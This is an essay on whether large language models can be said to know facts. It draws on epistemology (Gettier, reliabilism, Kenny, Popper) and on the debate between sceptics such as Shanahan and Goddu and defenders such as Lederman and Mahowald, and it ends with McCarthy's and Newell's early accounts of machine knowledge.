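# Whether language models can be said to know things

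## What it is to know a fact, and what a language model stores

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many factual questions correctly, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models know the answers.

Suppose a traveller wants to find out when the last train to Berlin leaves. The station clerk tells her 22:14. The timetable on the wall lists 22:14, the railway's database returns 22:14, and the chatbot on her phone writes, "The last train to Berlin leaves at 22:14." All four answers are right, but which of the four sources knows when the train leaves?

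Most people would say that the clerk knows the fact and the timetable doesn't. The database is a little harder, since people do say "the system knows you've already paid", though few would defend the remark if pressed. People disagree about the chatbot. The timetable is exactly as accurate as the clerk, so knowing must take more than accuracy, and an account of knowing has to explain what more it takes.

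### Three kinds of knowledge

English uses the verb "know" for several kinds of knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* starts with the three that introductory courses teach. A woman knows her mother and her friends by acquaintance. She knows that Turin is in Italy, and knowing that something is the case is called propositional knowledge. She also knows how to play the piano or make a pie. The clerk's knowledge of when the train leaves is propositional too, although we can describe it without the word "that". According to the same encyclopedia's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows who, when or whether by knowing the proposition that answers the question.

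Bertrand Russell gave acquaintance a stricter meaning than the everyday one. In 1912 he wrote that we are acquainted with anything of which we are directly aware, without inference and without knowing any truths about it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* adds that this awareness involves no judgement and no concepts. A system whose only input is text is unlikely to be acquainted with Berlin in this sense. The same is true of a person who has never been there, yet she may know that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

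Knowing how is more troublesome, because philosophers disagree about whether it is a form of knowing that. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it is not. If every intelligent act had to begin with considering a proposition, he reasoned, then that considering, which can also be done well or stupidly, would need an earlier act of considering, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposite view, intellectualism, in 2001. They held that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way of doing it. The standard objection is that a learner can watch a swimmer, hear truly from the instructor that this is a way in which she too could swim, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists reply that she knows the right proposition, but not in the practical form that know-how requires. Critics find the notion of a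 practical form obscure.

The disagreement between Ryle and the intellectualists bears on a popular compromise about chatbots, that they know how to write a paragraph but do not know any facts. The compromise is at least coherent if Ryle is right, but not if the intellectualists are, because on their view knowing how to do something includes knowing some facts. Either way, most of the dispute over language models is about knowledge of facts.

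### Truth, belief and justification

Philosophers call the verb "know" factive, meaning that "she knows that P" can be true only if P is true. Nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, however sure they feel, because it isn't one. But when a team comes back from a hopeless position to win in the last seconds, spectators may say they "knew" it was going to lose. Allan Hazlett argued from such talk in 2010 that the verb is not factive. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) consider the spectators' remark an exaggeration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, even Hazlett accepts that knowledge itself, as opposed to the verb, requires truth.

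So if the last train actually leaves at 21:50, neither the chatbot nor the clerk knew when it leaves. Whether they knew is an open question only when their answers are true.

Truth is not enough for knowledge, and the traditional account adds two conditions. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated the account as follows, for a subject S and a proposition P.

S knows that P if and only if:

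1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Belief here means outright belief, which requires having settled the question, not just being fairly confident. Doubts about whether knowledge requires belief go back at least to Colin Radford, who in 1966 described a man called Albert taking a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he has no idea when Queen Elizabeth died, but he guesses 1603 and is right. He gets many of the other questions right in the same way. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, since he must have learned it once and never lost it, but does not believe it. In 2013, Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel found evidence that many ordinary speakers react to the case as Radford did. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that a person so unsure does not know. The case is relevant to language models because it separates producing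 the right answers from being convinced of them.

Justification is whatever makes a belief more than a lucky guess. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. The believer does not need to have argued for the belief, though the word "justification" can suggest this. Most people know that five and five make ten, but they have never tried to justify that belief and would struggle to do so.

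Some philosophers think "know" also has a weaker sense that doesn't require justification. John Hawthorne's example is a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The answer seems to be the number who reply "Vienna", whatever their grounds. Many quiz-like tests of language models count correct replies in the same way. But the weak sense, as its defenders describe it, still requires true belief, and a count of correct replies shows belief only if we already accept that belief can be inferred from replies.

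Gettier set out the three conditions to show that they are not sufficient. In the first of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without knowing it, has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. But it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, while his evidence is all about Jones, and Gettier takes it to be clear that Smith does not know it.

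The railway example can be made into a case of this kind. Suppose the clerk relies on last year's timetable, which she has every reason to think is current. The railway has since redrawn the whole schedule, but by coincidence the last train still leaves at 22:14. Her belief is justified and true, but she does not know when the train leaves. A chatbot that had learned the time from the same timetable would not know either.

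Philosophers spent decades looking for a fourth condition that would exclude such luck. An early suggestion was that the belief must not rest on any false premise. This excludes Smith's case, but not cases in which the subject infers nothing and simply sees something misleading. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski described a general way to construct counterexamples to such proposals. One starts with a justified false belief that also meets the new condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by accident. The method works against any added condition that does not itself guarantee truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis has won wide acceptance.

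### Reasons within reach, or a process that works

A second argument runs alongside the search for a fourth condition, and it matters more for machines. It concerns what justification is.

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends entirely on what lies within the believer's own perspective. On the most common version of this view, her reasons must be available to her when she reflects. Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts she is unaware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the difference with two thinkers who are exactly alike on the inside. Internalists say that the same beliefs are justified for both, while externalists say they need not be.

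The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that caused it mostly yields truths. Ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning qualify, but wishful thinking and hunches do not. The theory doesn't specify exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, but it must be well above half and can be less than 100%. A few years earlier, David Armstrong had compared non-inferential knowledge to a thermometer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). A belief of the right sort reliably indicates the truth, as a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature.

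Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability is not enough for justification. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day Norman simply finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and the process behind it is reliable, but BonJour thought Norman was plainly not justified in holding it.

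Externalists have their own cases. Chicken-sexers sort male chicks from female ones with great accuracy but cannot say how, and some philosophers say they know which chicks are male. In 2020 Amia Srinivasan described Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner unable to shake the conviction that her host is racist against Arabs, though she can point to nothing he did. He is in fact racist, and she has picked up on cues without noticing them. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified. Norman and Nour are about equally short of available reasons, so if readers judge the two cases differently, something other than a lack of reasons must explain it. Jack Lyons suggests that one reason may be that readers assume Norman's power arose by a fluke rather than through learning that built on an inborn capacity.

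The choice between these theories hardly matters for the clerk, since she has reasons and is also reliable. It matters a great deal for the chatbot, because if reasons must be available to reflection, someone has to show that the system reflects, whereas if a reliable process is enough, its track record provides much of the evidence needed. Fred Dretske thought one advantage of reliability theories was that they better accommodate knowledge in non-human animals, and one might extend this reasoning to machines. But reliabilism is a theory about which *beliefs* count as justified or as knowledge. A thermometer has no beliefs, and Armstrong never meant his comparison to show that thermometers know the temperature. Reliabilism therefore removes one obstacle to saying that language models know things, but they would still need to have beliefs. It also doesn't solve Gettier's problem, which is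 one reason some externalists preferred other conditions, such as that the believer would not have held the belief if it had been false.

Williamson drew a different lesson from the failed analyses. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he proposed that knowledge is a basic mental state rather than a compound of belief and other ingredients. It is the most general mental state that a person can be in only if its content is true, and he argued that philosophers should use it to explain other things, such as evidence, which he identifies with what the subject knows. He accepts that whoever knows something has a true belief, and that knowledge has other necessary conditions, but he denies that it can be assembled from such parts. On his view, a critic can still argue that a language model fails to know because it fails some necessary condition. A defender has a harder task, because showing that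 the model meets the conditions of truth, belief and reliability would not prove that it knows. She would have to show that the model has mental states and that knowledge is one of them.

### How a language model works

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the machinery. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple units in layers, in which every connection has a numerical weight. The program first cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network then revises each list in the light of the others. That is how, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to reflect the connection with "class". At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one,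 given all the tokens so far:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

After "To be or not to", the model may give the token "be" the highest probability. The program adds a likely token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats. Many systems choose among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

The weights come from training. In pre-training, the network processes text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words in total. At each step it predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a pre-trained network, which engineers also call a base model. It continues text plausibly but is bad at following instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

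An assistant such as ChatGPT needs further training. Developers train the network on examples of requests with suitable responses, then adjust it to favour responses that people ranked highly for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Many assistants can also use tools, including search engines and databases. A pre-trained network could at best give the traveller a train time from some older text, whereas an assistant with access to the railway's database can look the time up. Looking the time up doesn't rule out knowing it, since the clerk may have done the same, but a claim about what "the model" knows can refer to either the pre-trained network or the assistant with its tools.

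Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that language models only predict tokens because developers pre-train them to predict tokens. The inference fails because models receive further training after pre-training, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe the result. This point is fair but limited. It shows that we can't conclude from the training objective that a model lacks knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that the model has any.

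### Where the fact is

The railway's database stores the departure time in a row that an engineer can find, correct or delete. A file of network weights contains only numbers, with no entry for Berlin. Pre-training adjusted those weights over many sentences about Germany until the input "The capital of Germany is" led to a high probability for "Berlin". The network is best described, in brief, as storing a disposition to produce the fact. This disposition depends on a great many weights that are also used for other facts and for grammar.

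The network also differs from the machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stores every possible conversation in a giant table and looks up what to say next. Millière and Buckner note that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that their training data did not contain.

Researchers can study a network's internal states as well as its output. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a feature of a sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural, from the numbers the network computes while processing it. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network might not use it. Experimenters therefore also erase the information to see whether the network's behavior changes. When Karim Lasri and colleagues did this for grammatical number in 2022, the network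 became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A network can thus use information in a way researchers can identify, even if that information has no address like a database row's. Millière and Buckner add that even both results together do not establish that the network represents anything, because a representation must be capable of being wrong, and determining when it is wrong requires a theory of what the internal state is for.

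The lack of a record does little by itself to settle whether a language model knows a fact. Anyone can read 22:14 off the timetable and nobody can read it off the clerk's brain, yet of the two, only the clerk knows the time.

People defend four views on whether language models know things. Sceptics hold that the models know nothing, because they contain information but lack something that knowing requires, such as belief or awareness. Others, many of them computer scientists, use an operational definition, under which a system knows whatever it answers correctly on a chosen test. A third group uses "know" in its ordinary sense and holds that a chatbot that answers questions well knows things in the same sense as the clerk. And some philosophers hold that machines have a different kind of knowledge from the kind people get through contact with the world, one that consists of reliable success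 at a task such as predicting text.

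## The case that language models know nothing

Sceptics can accept that chatbots give right answers. A station timetable gives right answers too, but it doesn't know when the trains leave, as a clerk might. Sceptics think a language model is like the timetable, though they disagree about why. Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson say that only agents know things and that a model is a tool. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, says that predicting words is different from making claims that are judged by whether they fit the world. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny, writing decades before ChatGPT, held that knowing is an ability, which a mere store of information lacks.

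Any of these arguments might prove too much. A honeybee flies back to a good patch of clover, and many people would say that it knows where the clover is. If an argument that chatbots know nothing also implies that the bee knows nothing, it probably sets the standard for knowledge too high, or else it concerns only the sort of knowledge that people express in sentences. An argument might also prove too little, by applying to the bare pre-trained network but not to one that engineers have connected to a search engine or a camera, or given a goal.

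### Maps and abacuses

*LLMs don't know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024) replies to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had proposed that language models have a kind of knowledge that consists in success at predicting text. The reply argues that a map does not know the way home and an abacus has no talent for arithmetic. People need knowledge to make or use a map, but the knowledge is theirs. The map isn't ignorant either. It has nowhere to go, just as the abacus has no debts to pay, so it isn't the kind of thing that could either know or fail to know. This is a stronger claim than that language models know very little. If they were merely ignorant, they might learn, but on this view a bigger network with more training would still only be a better tool.

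Yildirim and Paul conceded that it takes a leap of faith to think that language models could acquire causal knowledge of the world. Goddu and colleagues count three leaps. One is to suppose that a model of something can become the thing it models. They argue that engineers designed ChatGPT to produce text like a person's, so the resemblance is unsurprising and is no sign that there is a writer. Its answers are true and relevant by its readers' standards, and the tasks it performs are theirs. Another leap is to suppose that finding statistical patterns in text could teach a model what causes what. The last is to treat a model as an agent. Strictly speaking, they write, a model doesn't perform tasks or do anything else, so it is in no position to know anything.

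Goddu and colleagues illustrate the point about causes with coloured lights on a wall. Someone indoors sees green, yellow, red, then green, yellow, red again, and correctly predicts that green will come next. She may have no idea that the colours come from a traffic light outside, or what would make them stop. To understand that, she needs the idea of one thing producing another. They think that people get this idea from their own and others' purposeful actions, and that no amount of watching sequences could supply it. Even if they are right, the woman still knows that green comes next. So the example shows at most that a mere predictor's knowledge is limited, not that it knows nothing. Many facts can also be known without causal understanding. A child can know that Berlin is the capital of Germany without any idea of how it became the capital.

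The warning about confusing models with the things they model is right in some cases, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a program that simulates an adding machine seems to add, so some models of a thing are also instances of it. It is an open question whether knowing is more like raining or adding. Goddu and colleagues would deny that the program adds, just as they deny that an abacus calculates. In their view, people calculate with the abacus. They can say this only because they already hold that tools do nothing, so the whole case depends on the claim about agents.

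The fact that models perform our tasks can't be enough to show that they know nothing. A railway clerk looks up train times because she is paid to, but she still knows them. A sheepdog works for a farmer, and breeders spent generations shaping what it wants to do, yet it knows where the sheep are. The clerk and the dog presumably differ from a map in that they also have wants of their own, and Goddu and colleagues write about the differences that people need and want to make as social, biological organisms. A bee easily meets this condition too, since it feeds itself and its colony. Goddu and colleagues also say that other animals have instrumental knowledge in the usual sense, which in psychology means learning what one's own actions bring about.

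Connecting the network to a search engine would not affect this argument, because a map that one can search is still a map. It is harder to say whether an assistant has a task of its own. When a traveller asks an assistant to book the cheapest seat to Berlin, it may compare fares, find that a booking has failed and try another train. The goal came from the traveller, as the clerk's came from the railway, but it guides everything the assistant does for the next few minutes. Whether this counts as a task of the assistant's own depends on whether such a task must serve its own needs, which the assistant does not have, or whether it is enough to steer by a goal and change course when something gets in the way. If that is enough, the comparison with an abacus, which does nothing until someone moves the beads, no longer fits. Goddu and colleagues seem to have needs in mind. They would then have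 to show that a thing without biological needs cannot know, and in their two-page letter they cite other work for that claim rather than argue for it.

### Bob and BOT

Shanahan's argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is about what the network computes. He imagines that Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, and it gives the same answer. She might reasonably say that both of them knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" would mean the same thing in both cases.

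Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes. He wants to tell her a fact, and he has some idea of what she already knows. He could also check whether he is right by looking in a book, asking someone who has been there, thinking it over or arguing about it. All of these ways of checking depend on standards outside Bob.

When Alice asks BOT a question, the surrounding program places it at the end of a prepared text that she doesn't see. The text introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample questions with their answers. The program adds this text because a network continues a script more reliably than it answers a bare question. The network then supplies likely words for the next line of the script. Shanahan concludes that BOT has no intention of telling Alice anything and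 doesn't even know that someone has asked.

Shanahan argues that even if the network knows which words usually follow which others, this is not knowledge of the facts they express. He calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. The two must differ, because "little" is likely to come after "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*. Similarly, a network will complete a sentence about the first man on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" and one about Frodo's return, in Tolkien's novels, with "the Shire". Readers know that the first completion is about the real world and the second about an invented one, but for the network, according to Shanahan, both are only likely continuations.

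The distinction is sound, but its implications are easy to overstate. The nursery rhyme shows that a system can predict words where there is no fact to know, but not that a system which predicts "Burundi" knows only about words. Bob can finish the rhyme too, and that doesn't show he knows no geography. Shanahan's claim that the bare network knows nothing *because* it only predicts sequences comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. He anticipates the objection that a network which learns to predict text well enough may develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that these mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth, because the network has nothing outside its text to check its words against.

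The argument depends on this premise, which is open to question. If Burundi were north of Rwanda, atlases and encyclopedias would put it there, and a network trained on them would learn to do the same. The network's output therefore depends indirectly on the facts, much as the answer of a person who has only read about Burundi does. The bare network can't check afterwards, but neither can a prisoner in a cell with no books, and he still knows where Burundi is. Shanahan can reply that the prisoner has spent a lifetime checking things. His requirement is a general one, that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from the world.

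Shanahan's denial is also milder than that of Goddu and colleagues. He explains in a note that when he asks whether BOT "really" knows, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we had learned more about how BOT works. He doesn't assume that there is a deep fact to discover. He doesn't object to saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, since nobody takes this to mean that the phone could try harder. With chatbots, he worries that people will forget they are speaking loosely and will expect human strengths and weaknesses where chatbots have different ones.

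In the journal version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan then considers what would change if the network were part of something larger. He thinks training on people's ratings makes little difference. A network might at first be as likely to praise an invented politician, Boris Frump, as to insult him, and after raters have rewarded neutral answers it may call him a well-known politician. It is still producing likely words, but now they are ones that raters approve of. He thinks access to sources such as Wikipedia does make a difference, because a system that looks for evidence and corrects itself has a form of access to something outside its own text. He finds the word "belief" a little less misleading for such a system.

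He is more cautious about images. Most systems of the time that combined text with pictures relied on fixed correlations between the two, so a system might report a dog because it had detected a kennel. He can imagine a better system that would check its guesses about a picture and retrain itself not to repeat the false ones. He also discusses SayCan, a robot system in which a language model rates how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge to clear up a spill, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge whether the action is feasible. Words do play a part between perception and action in this system, but the robot has a tiny repertoire, and its language model learned from text alone, without ever talking to anyone in a world they shared.

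So Shanahan's firm denial covers only the bare network and simple programs like BOT. A chatbot that queries the railway's database before giving the traveller a time already goes some way towards meeting his requirements. He wrote about the systems of 2022 and 2023, and his concessions matter more now that ordinary assistants search for information and accept images.

Whether a bee can know anything depends on which of Shanahan's demands one applies. If knowing requires arguing with peers about what is true or sharing a language with us, the bee knows nothing. But it does change course when it finds the clover gone, which roughly meets the demand for sensitivity to evidence. Shanahan can accept this, because he is asking when a sentence expresses a belief, and he separates his argument from that of Donald Davidson, who doubted that there could be belief without language. But an assistant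 that checks its sources may also meet this more lenient demand, which is a problem for the sceptic.

### Containing knowledge and having it

Shanahan accepts that a language model *contains* knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but denies that either of them knows anything. This distinction reflects a difference in how English uses the noun and the verb. We can say that a library contains a great deal of knowledge about Burundi without thinking that the library knows where Burundi is.

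Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it. In "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a 1967 lecture reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he complained that philosophers had studied only subjective knowledge, the kind that belongs to somebody's mind. He was more interested in the theories, problems and arguments recorded in books and journals, which exist whether or not anyone is thinking about them. In one of his examples, a computer calculates and prints a set of logarithm tables, which then sit unread in libraries for years. Popper says that the tables contain objective knowledge, although nobody has ever known most of the figures in them. He would presumably have said the same of a true sentence that a chatbot produced and nobody read. So one can consistently hold that a language model contains a great deal of knowledge and that it knows nothing.

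From the 1970s onwards, Kenny distinguished containing information, which is a state, from knowing something, which is an ability. A timetable contains the train times but can't do anything with them. A clerk who knows them can tell someone when a train leaves, run for it herself or notice a misprint in the timetable.

In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) distinguishes an ability from its possessor, its use and its "vehicle", the part that makes it possible. A man can know the hymn "Adeste Fideles" for years without singing it. The vehicle of a car's ability to slow down is its brakes, and the vehicle of a person's mental abilities is the brain. Kenny thinks that people who say the brain knows English confuse the vehicle with the possessor, which is like saying that the brakes, rather than the car, can slow down. Similarly, an event may leave a trace in the nervous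 system, but the trace is not a memory, just as the change that recording makes to a tape is not a memory and playing the tape is not remembering.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker continued this argument in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They objected to colleagues who wrote that brains know, believe and decide, arguing that those verbs apply to the whole animal. They added that we say a book or a filing cabinet contains knowledge because it has true sentences written in it, and that a brain contains no knowledge in that sense. By their standard, a file of network weights doesn't either, since it contains no sentence about Berlin. Shanahan's comparison with an encyclopedia would then credit the model with too much.

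The claim that language models, unlike people, lack an ability fits the file of weights, which is as inert as the timetable, but it fits a running chatbot much less well. The chatbot can give the departure time in reply to questions worded in many ways, put it into French and work out how long the traveller has to wait. Kenny's example of the car shows that a lifeless thing can have abilities, so one could describe the chatbot as the possessor of an ability and the weights as its vehicle. A pocket calculator meets the condition Kenny sets in *The Origin of the Soul*, a Gifford Lecture of the early 1970s, where he remarks that whatever knows the multiplication table must be capable of output that matches the table but need not be built like it.

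In the same lecture, Kenny gives a different reason for not concluding that calculators know arithmetic. He defines the mind as the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, which he takes to be abilities to operate with symbols, and adds that the symbols must get their meaning from their user's activity. Computers, he says, do operate with symbols, but we give those symbols their meaning. To mean something is to intend something, and whoever intends something has purposes. Kenny's case against the computer therefore also ultimately rests on its having no purposes, which brings him close to Goddu and colleagues.

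On this definition dogs don't have minds, but Kenny grants that a dog is conscious and may well think that its master is at the door. So an animal without symbols can have thoughts about the world, and nothing he says rules out the bee knowing where the clover is. Bees and dogs learn about the world through their senses, and people also learn through symbols whose meaning they help to create. A network that has only ever received text has no senses, and on Kenny's account it has no symbols of its own. I think this is the most persuasive way to put his case, but it clearly weakens once the system has a camera. Borrowing the meaning of one's words also can't be a defect in itself, because, as Kenny points out, even the words we use when we talk to ourselves get their meaning from the community whose language we speak.

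### Libraries and librarians

Sceptics who say that language models know nothing still have to explain why the models are so often right. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's answer is that they pass on what other people know. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, as a new way for people to use information that others have gathered. They also compare the models with markets, where the price of a product sums up a huge number of facts about who wants it and how hard it is to make, and buyers can act on the price without learning any of those facts. One might add that a price is very informative even though it knows nothing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

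Farrell and colleagues contrast such technologies with humans and other animals, who perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. A bee does at least the first few. Farrell and colleagues don't rule out a machine doing all of them, and they mention robotics as a field where people are trying. But they deny that more data and computing power will turn a large model into an agent. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their article, calls it a category error to see such models as agents in the making.

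One of the four, Cosma Shalizi, put the view more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), published on his own website. He writes that language models lack goals even in the sense in which a thermostat has one. A user can instruct a model to be an agent, but the model then just produces the sort of text that tends to follow a description of an agent. He says that fearing it might become one makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue running wild. This is a good reply to anyone who takes a chatbot's description of itself at face value. It is less convincing about an assistant that rebooks a failed train reservation, because a thermostat's goal is only to correct the temperature when it drifts, and the assistant similarly corrects the failed booking.

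Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the library comparison against the objection that language models, unlike libraries, produce sentences nobody has written before. According to this view, which they call "bibliotechnism", models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so whatever their words mean must derive from what people meant. Similarly, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

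Lederman and Mahowald then ask whether copying can produce new sentences that mean something. A program that picks single words at random from a pile of texts copies meaningful words, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think it wouldn't have produced a sentence, just as wind that blew sand into the same shape wouldn't have. A program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald say that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models preserve intelligibility as well as grammar, whereas a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible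 text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. New sentences can thus get their meaning from old ones, so the sceptic can explain them without attributing a mind to the model.

New names are harder to explain, because a library does not give new names to things, though a librarian might. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, became paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a second task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters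 and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

A bibliotechnist could look for some other human being whose intentions give the name its meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But they expect that models without such training could do the task nearly as well.
- The model's makers. A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker meant the numbers as temperatures. But two teams might build the same network, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's network produced meaningful text.
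- The user who wrote the request. But a random process might happen to generate the same request, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- The reader. They find this the most promising reply, though a reader would understand a sentence in the sand equally well whether a person or the wind had made it, and they think only the person's sentence means anything.

Most of these replies rest on judgements about imaginary cases, and a sceptic could reject those judgements. She could also say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald admit that this would save bibliotechnism, but only by treating an apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

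Lederman and Mahowald prefer a simpler explanation, that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They rely on interpretivism, which they call interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground would, because it is just as simple and predicts more accurately what apples do. But when a woman buys coffee, the explanation that she wants coffee and believes the shop sells it is far simpler than one in terms of her cells. Without claiming that interpretivism is true, Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who gives it some chance of being true should become more confident that language models have beliefs. Their standard for belief is low, since they think that rabbits and spiders have beliefs too, and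 it requires neither tools nor a body.

How much the example supports them depends on what the model does next. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the same day, so the description of Marion Starlight doesn't quite settle who she is. If the model meant Robespierre, its later answers should all fit him. One could test this by asking it the same follow-up questions many times, each time from the same point in the conversation. If some answers fit Saint-Just instead, the model would seem never to have settled on anyone and only to have kept each new sentence consistent with the earlier ones. Lederman and Mahowald report no such test. They introduced the task to show what would follow if models succeeded at it, and they say that establishing how reliably models do so would take much more work. Answers that consistently fit Robespierre would be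 evidence of belief, which is one of the things Shanahan says BOT lacks. They would not persuade Goddu and colleagues, who could accept every answer and still say that people had built a very good tool for producing them.

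## How computer science defined knowledge for programs and databases

Programmers said that their tools knew things decades before large language models existed. An engineer might say that a computer can delete a packet of data once it "knows" that the packet has arrived, or that a chess program settled for a draw because it "didn't know" the rule about repeated positions. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, several computer scientists tried to work out what such remarks meant. Most of them wanted definitions that would help people design and repair programs, and each definition kept only some of what the ordinary word "know" requires.

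### The thermostat and the booking program

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought such remarks were often correct. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

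McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, whether the heating is on, or its own beliefs.

McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he chose the example partly to provoke colleagues who considered such language sloppy. The language is more useful for larger systems. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, which kept a controller from shutting off the hot water when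 it "tried" to. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system *knew* it couldn't shut off the water, since it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it. But if someone cut a thermostat's wires to the furnace, he would still say that the thermostat knew whether the room was too cold, because that would help the person repairing it.

McCarthy sets conditions for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change in response to observations, and explain the machine's behavior as a way of pursuing its goals. A good ascription should also use as few beliefs as possible, so it should ascribe none to a stone.

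The philosopher John Searle called the claim that thermostats have beliefs his favourite exaggeration on behalf of computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). That is more mockery than argument, but it is doubtful that the claim passes McCarthy's own test. Someone who believes that the room is too cold can usually also put on a sweater, complain, or wonder whether the window is open. McCarthy says that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold". Ascribing the belief to a thermostat therefore seems to convey much less about it than ascribing the same belief to a person conveys about the person.

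Allen Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1980) tied knowledge more closely to goals. An engineer can describe one computer as electrical circuits, as logic gates or as a running program, mostly ignoring the levels below the one she is using. Newell proposed a further level, above the program, at which the computer is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. The agent obeys what he called the principle of rationality: if it knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer must ascribe to the agent to work out its behaviour from this principle.

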